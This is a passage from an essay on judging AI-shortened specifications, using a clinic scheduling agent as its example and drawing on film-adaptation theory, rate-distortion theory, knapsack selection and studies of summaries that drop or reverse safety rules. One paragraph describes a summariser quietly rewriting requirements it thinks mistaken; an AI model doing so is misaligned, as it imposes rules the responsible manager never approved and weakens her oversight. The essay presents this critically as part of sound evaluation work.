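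A list of what Tolkien considered essential might have prevented some of this. According to *TCG Letter #1681*, an entry in an online guide to his correspondence, he began a letter in April or May 1958 to explain which changes and reductions he would tolerate. By then the scriptwriter had already written the script and chosen what to cut.

The case also illustrates why an author's consent is weak evidence of faithfulness. According to Tolkien Gateway's summary of the fuller text of the 1957 letter, Tolkien could have tolerated parts of the storyline for a large profit. A manager might similarly approve a poor short version because the agent is due to start on Monday. The judge should ask her separately whether she accepts the version and whether it keeps what she considers essential.

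Ferré thinks Peter Jackson's *The Fellowship of the Ring* (2001) did much better, but he identifies a loss in one small change. In the book, the hobbit Frodo is about to put on the Ring when the Black Rider who is hunting him happens to leave. In the film, his companion Sam stops him. The plot continues unchanged, but Ferré argues that the original scene introduces a major question about chance and fate. He also regrets that the film sets aside whatever doesn't directly advance the main plot. Keeping all the cardinal functions would not have satisfied him, because he considers a slow pace and a sense of a wider world essential to the book.

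### Measuring how much of a book survives

Critics like Ferré rely on their own reading. Pial and colleagues tried to measure adaptation automatically by matching 40 scripts with the books they were based on. They used the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to find similar stretches in genes and proteins.

A language model first converts each paragraph of the book and the script into a list of numbers, so that paragraphs with similar content get similar lists. Each pair of paragraphs then receives a score

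*S* = 2σ(*z* − 0.6) − 1.

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the pair's similarity exceeds the average for random pairs, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A pair with *z* = 2.6 scores 0.76. A pair with average similarity (*z* = 0) scores −0.29, so unrelated paragraphs usually count against a match.

The algorithm then looks for runs of matching paragraphs. The best score for a run ending at book paragraph *i* and script paragraph *j*, written *H*(*i*, *j*), is the largest of these four values:

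- *H*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *S*, which pairs the two paragraphs and extends the run
- *H*(*i* − 1, *j*) − 0.7 + max(0, *S*), which skips a book paragraph or matches it to a script paragraph already in use
- *H*(*i*, *j* − 1) − 0.7 + max(0, *S*), which does the same for a script paragraph
- 0, which abandons the run

Suppose two consecutive script paragraphs match the first and third of three book paragraphs, and each match scores 0.76. The run scores 0.76 − 0.70 + 0.76 = 0.82, so the algorithm continues it despite the skipped paragraph. If the script had skipped two book paragraphs, the score would have fallen below zero and the algorithm would have started a new run.

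Finally, the method divides the book into units of usually five to ten paragraphs and counts a unit as retained if at least half of its paragraphs match something in the script. The retention percentage is the share of the book that survives by this count. Pial and colleagues propose it as a measure of faithfulness, and they compared it with reviews that clearly described a film as faithful or unfaithful. They found such reviews for 18 adaptations, including these six:

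| Film | Share of book retained | Critics' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lost World: Jurassic Park* (1997) | 13.8% | Unfaithful |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* (2001) | 43.1% | Faithful |
| *The Wizard of Oz* (1939) | 72.9% | Unfaithful |
| *Die Hard* (1988) | 74.9% | Unfaithful |
| *The Two Towers* (2002) | 79.8% | Faithful |
| *Emma* (1996) | 91.7% | Faithful |

Across all 18 films, the rank correlation between retention and the critics' verdicts was 0.65, where 0 would mean no relationship. Eight films were judged faithful and ten unfaithful, and the faithful film had the higher retention in 70 of the 80 possible pairs. Retention is clearly related to what critics call faithfulness, but even the best cut-off would misclassify three of the 18 films. *Die Hard* kept far more of its book than *The Fellowship of the Ring* did.

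The correlation may also overstate how well the measure works, because the team left out four films with ambiguous reviews, the kind of case where a judge most needs help. One was *Anna Karenina*, which kept 22.1% of its book. The reviewer called the film largely faithful but noted that it omitted entire characters and Tolstoy's long discussions of Russian affairs.

### Why the share retained is a poor guide

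Retention counts equal amounts of text equally, whether a passage contains the turning point or describes the weather. It also fell as books got longer, with a correlation of −0.58, so a faithful film of a long novel will tend to score below a faithful film of a short one. A judge of shortened specifications therefore can't set one acceptable percentage for documents of all sizes.

Additions don't reduce the score either. A script could keep the whole book, add a fairy castle and still score 100%. A method that looks for similar content may also miss a reversal. It might well count the reversed form of R4, "Cancel appointments that patients do not confirm", as a match.

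Even the share of a book that its film retains is uncertain. People also labelled the units of six book-and-film pairs by hand, and the algorithm's percentage was higher than theirs every time. The gap was only 0.3 points for *The Princess Bride*, but for *Pride and Prejudice* the algorithm's figure was 89.4% and the annotator's was 48.6%. Only one person labelled each pair, so it's unclear how much a second reader would have agreed. An automatic score for a shortened specification needs a similar check by hand, preferably by two people.

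The study is more useful as evidence about what tends to survive. It found a consistent but small preference for dialogue, with 33 of the 40 adaptations keeping a larger share of passages with dialogue than of passages without it. Pial and colleagues divided the share of each kind of text retained by the share of the whole book retained. The average was 1.04 for dialogue and 0.97 for other text. In a film that kept half its book, these averages would mean keeping 52% of the dialogue and 48.5% of the rest.

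Dialogue suits a script, however important it is to the book. A summariser may likewise favour material that fits easily in a short list, such as features with a simple verb and object, over an exception with two conditions. If one type of content has mostly disappeared, a judge should check whether the author's priorities explain the loss or only the format does.

The Harry Potter films also show that more running time can preserve more of a book. According to the hand labels, the one film of the fourth book retained 27.6% of it. The seventh book is only slightly longer, but the studio split it into two films, which retained 40.3% and 24.7%, or 65% together if they never used the same passage. When hard requirements don't fit, asking for more space may work better than cutting further.

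### Whether fidelity is the right standard

Many scholars of adaptation would reject attempts to measure fidelity. Leitch (2003), in *Twelve Fallacies in Contemporary Adaptation Theory*, calls fidelity unattainable, undesirable and theoretically possible only in a trivial sense. A source will always be better at being itself than any adaptation, so the comparison is unfair. When Gus Van Sant remade Hitchcock's *Psycho* in 1998, promising to follow it shot by shot, critics treated every departure as a betrayal. Leitch argues that the only perfectly faithful remake would have been a re-release of the original. He also complains that scholars keep asking whether a film is good when they could ask how it works.

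Robert Stam is more sympathetic to disappointed readers. In a 2000 essay, translated into Spanish as *Más allá de la fidelidad*, he accepts that "unfaithful" expresses a real feeling that a film has missed what readers valued most in a book. But he doubts that literal fidelity is possible when the medium changes. In the novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, Ma Joad looks through a box of keepsakes, including photographs and earrings. John Ford's film follows the passage closely, but Ford had to choose particular photographs, and he added firelight, music and a moment when she tries on the earrings.

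Stam also asks what a film should be faithful to. A film of *War and Peace* that included every detail of the plot might run thirty hours. The author's intentions are also hard to follow, because authors may conceal them or not fully know them. And he denies that a novel contains a core of meaning that an adapter could extract, since the same text supports many readings and these change over time. If he is right, Tolkien's "heart of the tale" is one reading of the book, although one with unusual authority.

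Other scholars have defended a more modest role for fidelity. Livingston (2010), in *On the appreciation of cinematic adaptations*, argues that an adaptation deliberately imitates many features of its source while departing from it in other ways. Appreciating it as an adaptation therefore requires comparing the two, partly for fidelity. Fidelity isn't always a merit, however. As Harold reports, Livingston thinks Roman Polanski's *Tess* (1979) handles an unread letter better than Thomas Hardy's novel does, but a viewer has to compare them to see the improvement.

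MacCabe, Warner and Murray (2011), in *True to the spirit*, likewise accept much of the criticism but want to put fidelity "back into play". Their collection explores how newer approaches can allow for forms of fidelity without treating the film as a mere copy. They also take seriously that filmmakers and audiences care about fidelity, even though literal fidelity may be impossible.

The case against fidelity is weaker for specifications. Leitch's re-release corresponds to handing over the full document, which the length limit rules out. The judge is comparing short versions of the same length, and one can be more faithful than another without being perfect. Stam's point about unavoidable additions also applies much less, because a summariser working in words doesn't have to choose an actress or light a room.

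The author's priorities provide an answer to Stam's question about what to be faithful to. The clinic's manager can say what she wants kept, whereas a screenwriter can't ask Tolstoy. If the manager has left and nobody knows her reasons, the judge, much like Stam's reader, has several plausible readings and can't prove that any of them was hers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A film may be good because it departs from its source. Open Letters Monthly's *The Original Wasn't Better* cites *The Wizard of Oz*, which cuts many episodes and combines some characters from L. Frank Baum's book, yet remains a landmark of American cinema. Few people who enjoyed *Die Hard* knew it was based on a novel, and not knowing didn't make the film worse for them.

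People who rely on a short specification can lose a lot without knowing it. A nurse who has never seen R3 may allow messages that reveal a diagnosis, and the patient bears the consequences. A summariser who thinks a requirement is mistaken can tell the manager, who has the authority to change it. If the summariser instead quietly improved the specification while shortening it, as Polanski improved on Hardy, the manager would be responsible for rules she hadn't approved.

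Barthes's distinction applies only partly to specifications. Some requirements resemble cardinal functions because others depend on them. For instance, the waiting list (R8) depends on replies from patients (R2). A summariser can find them by deleting each requirement in turn and checking whether any others stop making sense.

The same test would not select the privacy rule (R3). Without it, the agent still sends reminders, takes replies and fills empty slots, and no other requirement depends on it. Dropping R9, which covers the message logs, would also leave the daily routine intact. A summariser who kept whatever drives the action might therefore produce version A, and so might one guided only by the stated purpose.

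Barthes also had a category, indices, for units that contribute to something diffuse, such as atmosphere, rather than to the chain of events. Prohibitions resemble indices in one respect, because a rule like R3 applies to every message without causing any of them. But the clinic can't do without R3 the way a story can often do without some of its atmosphere.

A novel also has a single, fixed plot, so a critic can look back from the ending and see which events mattered. A specification has to cover many sequences of events that haven't happened yet. R4 has no effect in most conversations, such as when a patient replies "yes" to a reminder. But if a patient doesn't reply at all, only R4 keeps her appointment from being cancelled. A summariser who judged importance from a typical day would regard R4 as filling.

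The deletion test therefore also needs to cover what the agent could do after the cut that the full specification forbids. Without the logo (R7), the agent could at worst send a plain message, but without R3 it could name the oncology department in a text that a patient's employer might see.

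## Deciding what each requirement may lose and what fits the limit

To set a standard before reading any short version, a judge needs the author's weights. The judge also has to list the requirements separately, note how much each one can change before it counts as lost, and count the words in each.

### Splitting the specification into requirements

A paragraph often contains several demands, and a judge who counts it as one item can't record that the shortened version kept only some of them. Under NASA's checklist for requirements, each statement should express one thought, but people disagree about what one thought is. *SpecGuardBench* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can check software against its specification, uses a more exact rule. A language model splits each specification until every piece can be violated without violating any other.

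A judge can apply this rule by imagining agents that misbehave. R2 lets patients confirm, cancel or rebook by reply. It splits into three because an agent could accept confirmations and cancellations but ignore requests to rebook. R4 forbids cancelling without the patient's explicit confirmation. It doesn't split, because "never cancel" alone would forbid even the cancellations that patients ask for, and "without the patient's explicit confirmation" alone requires nothing.

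Each piece therefore has to keep the meaning it had in the full text. *ReqGenX* (2026), a study of older requirements documents, also requires every piece to make sense in isolation, and stores the section's title with it. INCOSE's *Requirements Working Group RWG Status Update* (2022), from a professional body for systems engineers, lists rules that requirements should state conditions explicitly and not rely on headings or pronouns. The judge should copy any condition, exception or cross-referenced text into the entry it affects. If the clinic's text had "Offer them to the waiting list" after a sentence about cancellations, the entry would have to replace "them" with "freed slots". The rest of the wording should come straight from the source, so that the judge doesn't add its own idea of a sensible rule to the list.

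Splitting a requirement shouldn't change its total weight, so R2's three pieces should share its 8 points. If the judge gave each piece the full 8, the weight on replies would rise from 8 points of 61 to 24 of 77 only because the sentence contains three verbs. It is often simplest to select whole requirements and then check the pieces, since three separate statements take more words than the sentence they came from.

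### The least loss a limit allows

Rate-distortion theory is the mathematics of lossy compression. Its basic question, as Cover and Thomas (1991) put it in *Elements of Information Theory*, is how small the expected distortion can be at a particular rate, given a source and a measure of distortion. The rate is the space available, and the distortion is the loss. Somebody has to choose the measure, and a poor choice gives misleading results. If a speech recording starts a fraction of a second late, comparing the sound waves point by point gives a large error, though a listener would hear almost no difference.

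The earlier example of twenty yes-or-no questions with room for ten answers shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely, and that the loss *D* is the share of questions the reader gets wrong. The least space needed, in bits per question, is

*R*(*D*) = 1 − *H*(*D*), where *H*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*).

With half a bit per question, *D* is 0.11. The obvious method keeps ten answers and lets the reader guess the rest, which gets 25% of all answers wrong on average. A better code could more than halve that error rate, but it gets close to 11% only on very long lists.

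For a specification, the obvious method of keeping ten correct answers and leaving ten blank is still better. The clever code could get any answer wrong, including one about a hard requirement, and the reader couldn't tell which answers were wrong. With the obvious method, the reader can at least ask about the blanks. If the measure allows no wrong answers and counts each blank as one loss, no code can do better than keeping ten answers.

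Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to summaries in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*. The rate is the number of words, and the distortion is the number of questions that the summary can't answer. To find the shortest text that could answer a given number of questions, they sort the underlying statements by length and add up the lengths of the shortest ones. At the clinic, this method fits six requirements into 105 words: R1, R3, R4, R5, R7 and R10. No selection of whole requirements within 110 words could include more. But this selection keeps the requirement about the logo and drops the one about patients' replies, because the calculation gives equal weight to all questions at the same level of detail.

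A judge can't assume that a higher length limit will produce a better short version. Gong and colleagues asked various models for longer summaries of passages of about 5,000 tokens, then had a model answer questions using the summaries. It sometimes answered fewer questions with the longer ones. The team suggests that inconsistent or invented content may have interfered with its answers.

A low average loss can also include one serious loss. Cover and Thomas mention measuring the worst error instead, though their main theorem doesn't cover that case directly. For a hard requirement, the natural choice is to treat the loss as infinite. *Rate-distortion Theory with Non-finite Distortion Measures* (2014) shows that guaranteeing an error never happens can take more space than making it very rare. If answers are "yes" 11% of the time, half a bit per answer is enough to get a whole long list right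 almost every time, but getting every possible list right takes a full bit per answer.

### Five types of content and what each can lose

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) sets different limits for different kinds of content. It divides the contents of 396,934 files of agent instructions and related material from public repositories into five types. The clinic examples here are invented.

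| Type | What it can lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint: a rule whose violation causes a safety failure | Nothing | Never name a diagnosis or department (R3) |
| Procedure: steps for a task | Its wording, if the agent still does the same thing | Remind patients 48 hours ahead (R1) |
| Belief: a statement taken as fact | Small differences in meaning | The clinic closes at noon on Fridays |
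| Preference: a soft guideline | Detail, through summarising or merging | Open with a friendly greeting (R10) |
| Past event | Everything | The clinic changed its phone company in May |

For a constraint, the loss is zero if the new wording still implies the original rule, and infinite otherwise. To recognise constraints, the team's default classifier uses something close to the deletion test described earlier. For an item *i* in a body of knowledge *K*, it estimates

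margin(*i*) = max over actions *a* of [P(unsafe | *a*, *K* without *i*) − P(unsafe | *a*, *K*)].

An item's margin is the most that leaving it out would increase the chance of an unsafe outcome for any one action. A language model estimates the margin, and any item with a margin above 0.5 counts as a constraint.

The minimum safe budget is the total length of the constraints and procedures:

*B*ₘᵢₙ = Σ |*i*|, summed over the items *i* that are constraints or procedures.

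The shortening program, called TypeCompact, then works as follows:

1. It takes the classifier's estimate of how likely each item is to be a constraint and multiplies it by a factor for the item's source, from 1.5 for system instructions down to 0.6 for retrieved text. If the result reaches a threshold, or if the classifier can't decide, the program pins the item, which means it will copy it unchanged. It also records the rule's key words for a later check.
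2. It pins the items that are likely enough to be procedures. Everything else can be shortened.
3. It removes duplicates from the pinned items and adds up their length. If they exceed the budget, it returns the warning "Unsafe".
4. It divides the remaining space among the other items, compressing beliefs and preferences and replacing past events with brief placeholders.
5. It checks that every constraint's key words appear in the output. If any are missing, it restores the original rule or, if there is no room, returns "Unsafe".

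This program would probably refuse to shorten the clinic's specification to 110 words, because procedures R1, R2, R6 and R8 fill that limit by themselves and the two prohibitions need another 35 words. Yet the manager would happily give up the weekly report (R6). An item's type suggests how much its wording can change, but not how much the author values the item. A judge can use the types to set tolerances, but should guarantee space only to the requirements that the author calls hard.

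The mathematical basis comes from *A Rate-Distortion Analysis for Composite Sources Under Subsource-Dependent Fidelity Criteria* (Liu, Poor and colleagues, 2024), which analyses sources whose parts need different levels of accuracy, such as the foreground and background of an image. Sorting the parts before compressing them generally takes more space than the best possible code, even if the sorting is perfect, because that method also has to reproduce the labels. This is hardly a drawback for a specification, because readers benefit from knowing which sentences are strict rules.

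### How many safety rules survived

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared TypeCompact with ordinary compaction on 20 agent configurations. For ordinary compaction, they used the compaction command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet 4.6 and a prompt to keep every safety rule word for word. This method kept 53% of the rules after one round at half length and 10% after five rounds. TypeCompact kept 96% from the second round onwards.

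The team also tested single rounds at three lengths. MaRS-FL, the team's reconstruction of a rival method, ranks all items on one scale of usefulness and doesn't pin any type.

| Length kept | TypeCompact: rules | TypeCompact: procedures | Claude Code: rules | Claude Code: procedures | MaRS-FL: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 83% | 99% |
| 25% | 95% | 71% | 39% | 65% | 75% |
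| 10% | 80% | 47% | 24% | 54% | 43% |

At half length, MaRS-FL did almost as well as TypeCompact, so pinning whole types seems to matter mainly under tighter limits.

TypeCompact makes room for the rules by cutting other content. In a larger test on 50 configurations shortened to half length, it kept only 50% of beliefs and 51% of preferences. Keeping just the first part of each file preserved 75% of beliefs and 63% of preferences. TypeCompact's version might keep the rule against naming the oncology department but omit the clinic's closing time. It kept 84% of past events, although the method treats them as the most expendable content.

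### Doubts about the figures

The scores count only the rules that the study's own classifier labelled, so they leave out any rule it missed. TypeCompact copies the labelled rules unchanged, so a score near 100% follows from its design. In a sample of 200 items, GPT-5.4-mini, the model behind several of the classifiers, found 88% of the rules that an independent annotator had marked.

The team also cut every output to the budget before scoring it, so a model that wrote too much lost whatever came last, including any rules there. Some of the ordinary method's losses may therefore come from overrunning the limit rather than from dropping rules. TypeCompact's 95% and 80% are also puzzling. The scores exclude rules that the classifier missed, so these losses seem to come from a lack of room, but in that case the program should have returned "Unsafe" instead of a summary.

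The results over five rounds are also hard to interpret. Halving a text five times leaves about 3% of it, so length alone may explain much of the drop to 10%. But constraints made up 12% of the items in the team's labelled sample, and it's unclear how 96% of them could fit into 3% of the text. The paper also gives two ranges for the share of rules that survive one round of halving across four language models, 45–53% in its results and 19–42% in its discussion of limitations.

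A more practical problem is that models can miss rules phrased as plain facts. The team wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms each. When they asked GPT-5.4-mini simply to name each item's type, it recognised all the commands, conditionals and passive sentences, but only 62% of statements such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". A search for typical rule words found none of these statements. The margin test raised the share recognised to 90%, but lowered it by a few points for the other forms. About half of the safety sentences the team sampled from US drug labels were plain statements. At the clinic, "Message logs are legal records" sounds like background, but it implies that nobody may delete them.

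Other checks give TypeCompact mixed support. Human raters were stricter than the automatic test, often because the key words had survived without a qualifier. On a sample of outputs, they lowered TypeCompact's score from 91% to 86% and the score for keeping only the first part of a file from 64% to 41%. However, when agents worked through 200 medical scenarios, they acted correctly 98.0% of the time with the version that kept only the first part, 97.0% with TypeCompact's version, and 92.5% with Sonnet's summary.

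Despite these doubts, copying the hard requirements unchanged is sensible, because it takes little space when they are short and prevents the most serious losses. The judge must then decide what should fill the remaining space.

### Finding the best selection

This is a knapsack problem, named after a hiker who has to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. Mougouei and Powers (2020), in *Dependency-Aware Release Planning for Software Projects using Fuzzy Graphs and Integer Programming*, describe how software teams use the same calculation to choose features for a new release. Let *wᵢ* be the author's weight for requirement *i*, *lᵢ* its length, *B* the budget, and *xᵢ* a number that is 1 if the short version keeps the requirement and 0 if not. The task is to

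maximise Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, subject to Σ *lᵢxᵢ* ≤ *B*, with *xᵢ* = 1 for every hard requirement.

Taking the most valuable items first doesn't always give the highest total value. McDonald's *A Study of Global Inference Algorithms in Multi-Document Summarization* gives an example with three items worth 3, 2 and 2, with lengths 4, 3 and 2 and a length limit of 5. Taking the item worth 3 leaves no room for either of the others, but those two fit together and are worth 4. In his tests on news articles, a program that picked sentences one at a time tended to take long ones early and then run out of space.

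The same thing happens at the clinic. The hard requirements, R3 and R4, use 35 words and earn 18 points, which leaves 75 words. Adding R1, R2 and R9, the next in order of weight that fit, gives version B, with 105 words and 43 points. Replacing R9 with R5 and R10 uses the five spare words and gains a point. The best selection is therefore R1, R2, R3, R4, R5 and R10, with 110 words and 44 of the 61 points.

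No selection scores higher. R4, R1, R3, R2 and R5 have the most points per word, and together they take 100 words and are worth 42 points. R9 comes next, at 0.28 points per word. Even if the manager could keep part of R9, the ten remaining words would add only 2.8 points, for a total of 44.8. Whole requirements always add up to a whole number of points, so 44 is the maximum.

For a longer specification, a computer can add the requirements one at a time and record the best score for every length up to the budget. If *V*(*i*, *k*) is the best score using the first *i* requirements and at most *k* words, then

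*V*(*i*, *k*) = max[*V*(*i* − 1, *k*), *V*(*i* − 1, *k* − *lᵢ*) + *wᵢ*].

The first option leaves requirement *i* out. The second includes it and is available only if the requirement fits. The computer deducts the hard requirements from the budget before starting.

Forcing in R3 and R4 makes no difference here, because both are short and carry high weights. But if the privacy rule had been 60 words long, a calculation without forcing would have dropped it, because the best selection without the rule would have scored 40 and the best with it only 30.

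A judge shouldn't give much weight to a one-point lead. If the manager had given the message logs (R9) one more point, version B would have tied for first. Small changes in the word limit also change the best selection. The patient's language (R5) is in the best selection at 110 words, but not at 105 or 115. If the manager reserves five words for a note about what is missing, version B becomes the best choice.

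### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula gives each requirement a fixed value, whatever else the short version contains. But the waiting list (R8) depends on patients' replies (R2), so the judge can add the condition *x*₈ ≤ *x*₂, which allows R8 only alongside R2. *Integrated Requirement Selection and Scheduling* also lists pairs of requirements that depend on each other and pairs that conflict. Both kinds of pair need similar conditions.

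Treating every weak connection as a strict condition also causes problems. Mougouei and Powers point out that leaving out one requirement then removes every other requirement that benefits from it, even when there is room for them. They cite a simulation in which 2% more dependencies reduced the value of the best selection by almost 10%. A judge should add a condition only if one requirement is useless without the other. If it only loses some of its value without the other, the author can say how much.

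The formula also assumes that each requirement needs its own words. In *A Scalable Global Model for Summarization*, Gillick and Favre (2009) give a counterexample, "The cat drinks the milk in the kitchen," which covers everything in two other sentences, one saying that the cat is in the kitchen and the other that it drinks the milk. They score a summary by the ideas it covers, counting each idea once, and apply the length limit to its sentences. At the clinic, "Remind patients 48 hours ahead in their own language" might cover both R1 and R5 in nine words instead of 40. The maximum of 44 points therefore applies only to versions that copy whole requirements, and a version that combines them may score higher.

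A requirement can also have more than one acceptable length. Gillick and Favre describe a way to consider several shortened forms of a sentence and allow at most one into the summary. Suppose the manager agrees that the rule about message logs needs only ten words instead of 25. R1, R2, R3, R4, R5 and R9 would then fit exactly into 110 words and score 49. She needs to approve the shorter wording before anyone calculates with it, because the formula gives full credit to any wording the judge enters.

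Shortening sentences automatically is riskier than selecting whole ones. When Gillick and Favre let their program trim sentences as well as choose them, human scores for content fell from 0.345 to 0.323, and ratings of the language fell from 2.479 to 2.021. Current models write far better than that 2009 program, but they can still drop a condition when they shorten a sentence.

### When the hard requirements don't fit

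If the clinic's instruction field held only 30 words, R3 and R4 would not both fit as written. The judge should conclude that no acceptable selection exists at that length. Ranking the candidates by points would be misleading, because even the top-ranked one would lack a rule the manager considers essential.

Lost rules are easy to miss without an explicit check. In the few configurations where constraints and procedures took up more than 40% of the text, TypeCompact at half length returned "Unsafe" in 28% of cases and kept every labelled rule in the rest. Without its final check, the same configurations appeared to have kept everything but had lost an average of 57% of the rules they should have kept.

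The judge can suggest tightening the wording of the hard requirements, as long as someone checks that they still mean the same thing. If that isn't enough, the manager can find more space or decide that one of the requirements isn't hard. The summariser shouldn't make that decision for her.

Another option is to split the specification into several short documents, such as one for reminders and one for cancellations, and load only the one that applies. Each document then needs every hard rule that covers its subject. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this on 200 configurations. When they split the text by its headings, 40% of the configurations had at least one part that was missing a rule that applied to it. Copying the rules into every relevant part solved this but made the text 14.5% longer on average and 219% longer in the worst case. At the clinic, both documents would need the privacy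 rule, since either kind of message could reveal a diagnosis. Splitting therefore wouldn't help if the hard rules that apply to every message were already too long for the field.

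## Checking that the requirements kept still mean the same

Version B's 43 points are valid only if its five requirements still mean what the clinic's manager wrote. They do if the summariser copied them word for word, but most summarisers rewrite, so the judge has to compare each rewritten requirement with the original.

### Checking one claim at a time

The judge splits the short version into single claims and looks for the passage of the specification that deals with each one. The passage may support the claim or contradict it, or there may be no such passage. The usual score, as *HalluScan* (2026) defines it, is

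accuracy = claims that the source supports / all claims in the short version.

Version C of the clinic's specification matches version B except for R4, which the summariser changed to "Cancel appointments that patients do not confirm". The original contradicts this claim but supports the other four, which gives an accuracy of 4/5. R4 carries 9 points, so the points kept intact fall from 43 to 34 of 61. R4 is also a hard requirement, so version C is unacceptable.

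Omitting R4 would also have lost 9 points, and accuracy would have been perfect. But version C is more dangerous than that omission, because an agent with no rule about cancelling might leave a silent patient's appointment alone, whereas an agent following version C would cancel it. The judge should therefore report contradictions separately from omissions.

The score also depends on how the judge splits the text into claims. A judge who counts R2's three kinds of reply as separate claims would give version C 6/7, or 86%, instead of 80%. Models also split text differently. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article and Gemma-27b only 14. Two accuracy scores are comparable only if the judges followed the same splitting rule.

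People tend to forgive a single error in an otherwise accurate summary. *Averaging Bias* used five AI judges to rate every sentence of the summaries in four collections, then compared these ratings with people's overall verdicts. On two collections, the verdicts followed the average rating more closely than the worst one, whichever judge supplied the ratings. Results on the other two were mixed. In one collection, all five judges objected to at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful. An annotator rechecked 28 of those sentences and found that 22 were unfaithful.

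The clinic's manager might approve version C in the same way, since four of its five rules match hers exactly. The judge should ask her about each requirement separately and show her the original sentence next to the new one. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) requires similar evidence from an AI agent that extracts facts from long court records. For every fact, the agent must supply the exact text, the document and the location.

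### From entailment models to AI judges

Early automatic checks used models trained to decide whether one text implies another (entailment, or natural language inference). These models were trained on short examples and did poorly on whole documents. SummaC therefore compared texts sentence by sentence, according to *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026).

QAGS generated questions from the summary, answered each from both the summary and the source, and compared the answers. If the question is what happens when a patient doesn't confirm, version C supports the answer "the appointment is cancelled", but the full specification doesn't. FActScore split machine-written biographies into small facts and checked each against outside evidence. *FABLES* (2024) had people check claims in summaries of whole books.

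Many of the automatic methods cannot take in a long document at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe a common remedy. For each summary sentence *s*, a program finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds a few neighbouring sentences to each, which gives a set of passages *d*. A metric *M* then scores the sentence against every passage, and the program keeps the best result:

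score(*s*) = max over passages *d* of *M*(*s*, *d*).

On summaries of court judgments, the average score on one metric, AlignScore, rose from 0.36 with no neighbouring sentences to 0.64 with two on each side. Taking the maximum is risky for specifications because "Text the patient" would get full marks when compared with the sentence that says so, even if a later page exempts patients who have asked for letters.

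Mujahid and colleagues also tested whether six metrics respond to meaning or to wording. They had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should not affect their accuracy, such as paraphrasing them or using an equivalent negation. All six metrics changed their scores to some extent. Even the two most stable, UniEval and MiniCheck, handled negations poorly. A metric with this weakness might mark down "Cancel only with the patient's explicit confirmation", even though it keeps the meaning of R4. Only another automatic model checked that the rewrites kept their meaning, so some of the lower scores may have been justified.

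Researchers now often give the whole job to a large language model, which splits up the summary, consults the source and explains its verdicts. The model handles unusual wording better, but its verdicts still depend on what it was asked to look for.

### Distortions that an accuracy check can miss

A short version is accurate in the narrow sense if the original implies it. A shortened specification must also imply the original, or an agent following it may do things the specification's author ruled out.

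| Distortion | Original | Short version | Original implies short version? | Short version implies original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed negation | R4: never cancel without the patient's explicit confirmation | Cancel appointments that patients do not confirm | No | No |
| Lost condition | R4, as above | Never cancel | No | Yes |
| Changed number | R9: keep message logs for seven years | Keep message logs for at least five years | Yes | No |
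| Weaker verb | R3: never name a diagnosis or department | Messages should not name a diagnosis or department | Yes | No |
| Vague rule | R3, as above | Respect patients' privacy | Roughly | No |

An ordinary accuracy check would probably pass the last three. To catch them, the judge can try to imagine an agent that obeys the short version but breaks the original, such as one that deletes the logs in the sixth year. The judge can find the lost condition by imagining the opposite, an agent that obeys the original but breaks the short version.

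A summary can make a requirement's verb stronger or weaker. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that AI-written text uses "should" and "have to" less than contemporary human writers do, but uses "must" and "need to" at least as often. A summariser with the same habits might turn a recommendation into an order. In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), models overwhelmingly classified sentences with "must" or "have to" as obligations, even in a set of everyday statements that implied no obligation. An agent told that it "must" open with a friendly greeting (R10) may treat that requirement as being as binding as the privacy rule. Neither paper measured how often summarisers change the verbs in a specification.

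Compression can attach an exception to the wrong thing. In an example from *When Less is More* (2026), "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becomes "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny". The paper studied models that compress a text into a small set of numerical codes, from which another model reconstructs it. At 16-fold compression, replacing a LLaMA compressor of 3 billion parameters with one of 90 billion raised the reconstruction's overlap in wording with the original from 0.81 to 0.86, but lowered the share of correct answers to questions about details such as roles and qualifiers from 83% to 60%.

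The larger compressors also tended to replace unusual facts with familiar ones, such as changing a white strawberry to a red one. Written summaries work differently, and the effect of size may not carry over to them. Still, a judge should look closely at any number that departs from common practice. If most clinics send reminders 24 hours ahead, a summary may change the 48 hours in R1 to 24.

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) measured how often such details disappear. They altered terms in 300 radiology reports, for instance changing "mild" to "severe", and had six models summarise the original and altered reports for patients. A faithful summary should change when its report does, so they had GPT-5 list the differences it found between each pair of summaries.

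GPT-5-mini was the best summariser. For its summaries, the list lacked 8.1% of the altered disease terms, but 22.3% of the altered expressions of certainty and 21.2% of the altered descriptors, such as "substantial". It lacked changes to the word "suspicious" in 52% of cases. When shortening a specification, a summariser may reliably keep the main subject of a rule but still lose its conditions and exceptions, which play a similar part to these qualifying words.

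These rates probably overstate the problem for specifications. The models had to simplify the reports for patients, which makes them more likely to drop fine distinctions, and GPT-5 may have overlooked some changes that the summaries did include. The best models of late 2026 are also much stronger than GPT-5-mini.

The team also sorted 100 pieces of invented content from the summaries. Forty-five were follow-up recommendations that weren't in the report, and none was an invented body part. A judge of a shortened specification should watch for sensible-sounding advice that the author never gave.

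### Conclusions broader than the source

The largest study of lost qualifications concerns science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles they summarised. They looked for three changes:

- A finding about particular people becomes a statement about a whole group, with no "many" or "75%".
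- The past tense becomes the present, so a result from one sample seems to hold generally.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

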